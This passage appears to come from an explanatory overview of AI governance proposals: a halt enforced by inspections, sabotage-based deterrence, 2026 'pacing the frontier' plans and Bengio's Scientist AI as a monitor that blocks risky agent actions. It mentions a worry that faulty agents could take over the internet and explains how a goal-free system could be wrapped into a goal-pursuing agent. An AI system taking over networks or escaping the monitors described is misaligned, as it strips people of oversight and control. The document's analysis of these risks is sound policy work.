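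### Enforcement, power and war

A halt would create political risks as well as forfeit benefits. A government could use its enforcement powers against its opponents. An international body that decided who may eventually build superintelligence would have great influence over what came afterwards.

Supporters of a halt can answer that power could become far more concentrated without one, because whoever owned an obedient superintelligence would have much more power than any inspector. But that answer gets weaker with time if better training methods force inspectors to look for ever smaller computing clusters. The objection is therefore a strong reason to restrict research early, put inspectors under the supervision of courts, and require governments to justify the halt again every few years.

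Enforcement could also start a war. MIRI's draft lets members bomb a data centre as a last resort, and the country that owns it may have nuclear weapons. False accusations are likely because few suspicious sites would be breaking the rules. Suppose five out of 1,000 suspicious data centres hide forbidden training, and intelligence agencies judge each site correctly 99% of the time. The agencies would probably find all five, but they would also wrongly flag about ten others.

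Inspections would expose most of these mistakes before anyone used force. Without a treaty, a country that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence might attack anyway, with worse information and no agreed procedure. A treaty could therefore make war less likely overall, if inspectors could get in. The veto over inspections in MIRI's draft is dangerous because a country that couldn't inspect its rival would have to choose between trusting it and attacking.

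### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people would rely on that fear of attack instead of a treaty. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under their proposal, no state would try to dominate the others through superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start by hacking a training run and go on to attack power supplies or bomb data centres.

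The plan doesn't require rivals to trust each other or agree on how likely loss of control is. A state would have reason to sabotage its rival's project whether it feared that the rival would lose control of the superintelligence or use it to rule the world. But deterrence works only if the danger becomes visible while people can still stop it.

Critics doubt that governments could prevent superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a foreign government can't easily tell which training run would go too far. If AI did most of the research, the last steps might take only weeks, and they might depend on better methods that satellites can't detect. A government that waited for proof could be too late, but acting sooner might mean attacking an ordinary data centre.

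Sabotage also has to work almost every time. If a project had copies of its system in five data centres and saboteurs had an independent 80% chance of disabling each one, they would disable all five only about a third of the time. Even a successful attack would only delay the project, and its owner would probably rebuild underground. The threat of sabotage might make governments more cautious for a while, but it is much better suited to supporting a treaty than replacing one.

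### Slowing down without stopping

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI itself supported the idea and said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down.

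In September, Anthropic's CEO wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the day had come, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees.
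- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with China while keeping their controls on chip exports.

He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

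Pacing therefore assumes that people can mostly solve the problem of loss of control by studying models that haven't yet caused it. MIRI doubts this. The success of Anthropic's newer training methods gives Amodei's view some support, but only for models well short of superintelligence.

### How much time pacing would buy

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models generally. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

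The speed limit would make companies wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has committed to only 14 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to reach a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. But the real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

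Even two years may be too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down long enough on its own without falling behind. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing and look for ways to slow China down.

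Amodei says that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this kind of optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland's timetable is also a judgement, since nobody knows how long alignment will take. But if it takes longer than expected, his plan leaves more time to find out. Pacing is useful either way, because evaluators inside companies and an agreed way to slow down would make a later halt much easier to enforce.

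### Whether pacing serves the companies

Amodei says Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Karpf agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the head of the company that is winning proposes it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals got an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

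There are grounds to suspect a commercial motive. A rich company can afford expensive audits more easily than a new competitor can. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, so investors apparently didn't expect its voluntary limits to cost much.

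On the other hand, a waiting period for the strongest models would hurt the leading company most, since its rivals could catch up while it waited. Employees at several competing companies also asked for ways to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. Amodei's motives may well be mixed, which is a good reason for legislators to set the pace themselves and to exempt small developers from the expensive rules, but whether AI needs to slow down doesn't depend on his motives.

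### Powerful AI that doesn't pursue goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in the same 2025 paper where they compared AI to an invasive species. This system would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer was to be true. A Scientist AI would have no goals to bargain over, unlike the AI systems that Salib and Goldstein would give contract rights.

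A Scientist AI is meant to avoid overconfidence by considering many theories at once. Suppose an engineer asks whether opening a dam's gates would flood a village. One theory, with a 90% probability, implies that the village is safe, and another, with a 10% probability, implies a 50% chance of a flood. A system that used only the more probable theory would report no danger, while a Scientist AI would weight both theories by their probabilities and report a 5% risk.

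The Scientist AI could also supervise other AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. With a limit of 1%, it would keep the gates shut. Bengio and colleagues also hope it could speed up scientific research, including research on how to build safe agents.

This approach assumes that loss of control comes from systems that pursue goals, and that developers can build systems that understand a great deal without having goals. MIRI doubts the second assumption because it thinks solving long, difficult problems requires much the same abilities as pursuing a goal. Answering a question about a dam draws less on those abilities than running a laboratory for ten years, so the approach looks more promising for advice and supervision than for replacing agents altogether. People could also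 lose power gradually if they came to follow the machine's advice on everything.

Even a perfect Scientist AI, which would pursue no goals of its own, would be easy to misuse. A programmer could make it part of a system that pursues a goal, such as making a company rich, by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would most probably achieve that goal and then takes that action.

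Companies would have strong reasons to build agents, which they already sell because customers want work done. A company that offered only answers would lose business to one that offered finished software. A country that limited its army to a Scientist AI might fear a rival with autonomous weapons. A Scientist AI used to supervise agents would protect people only from agents whose owners had installed it. Governments would still have to stop anyone from building superintelligent agents without it, which would require much the same inspections as a ban on superintelligence.
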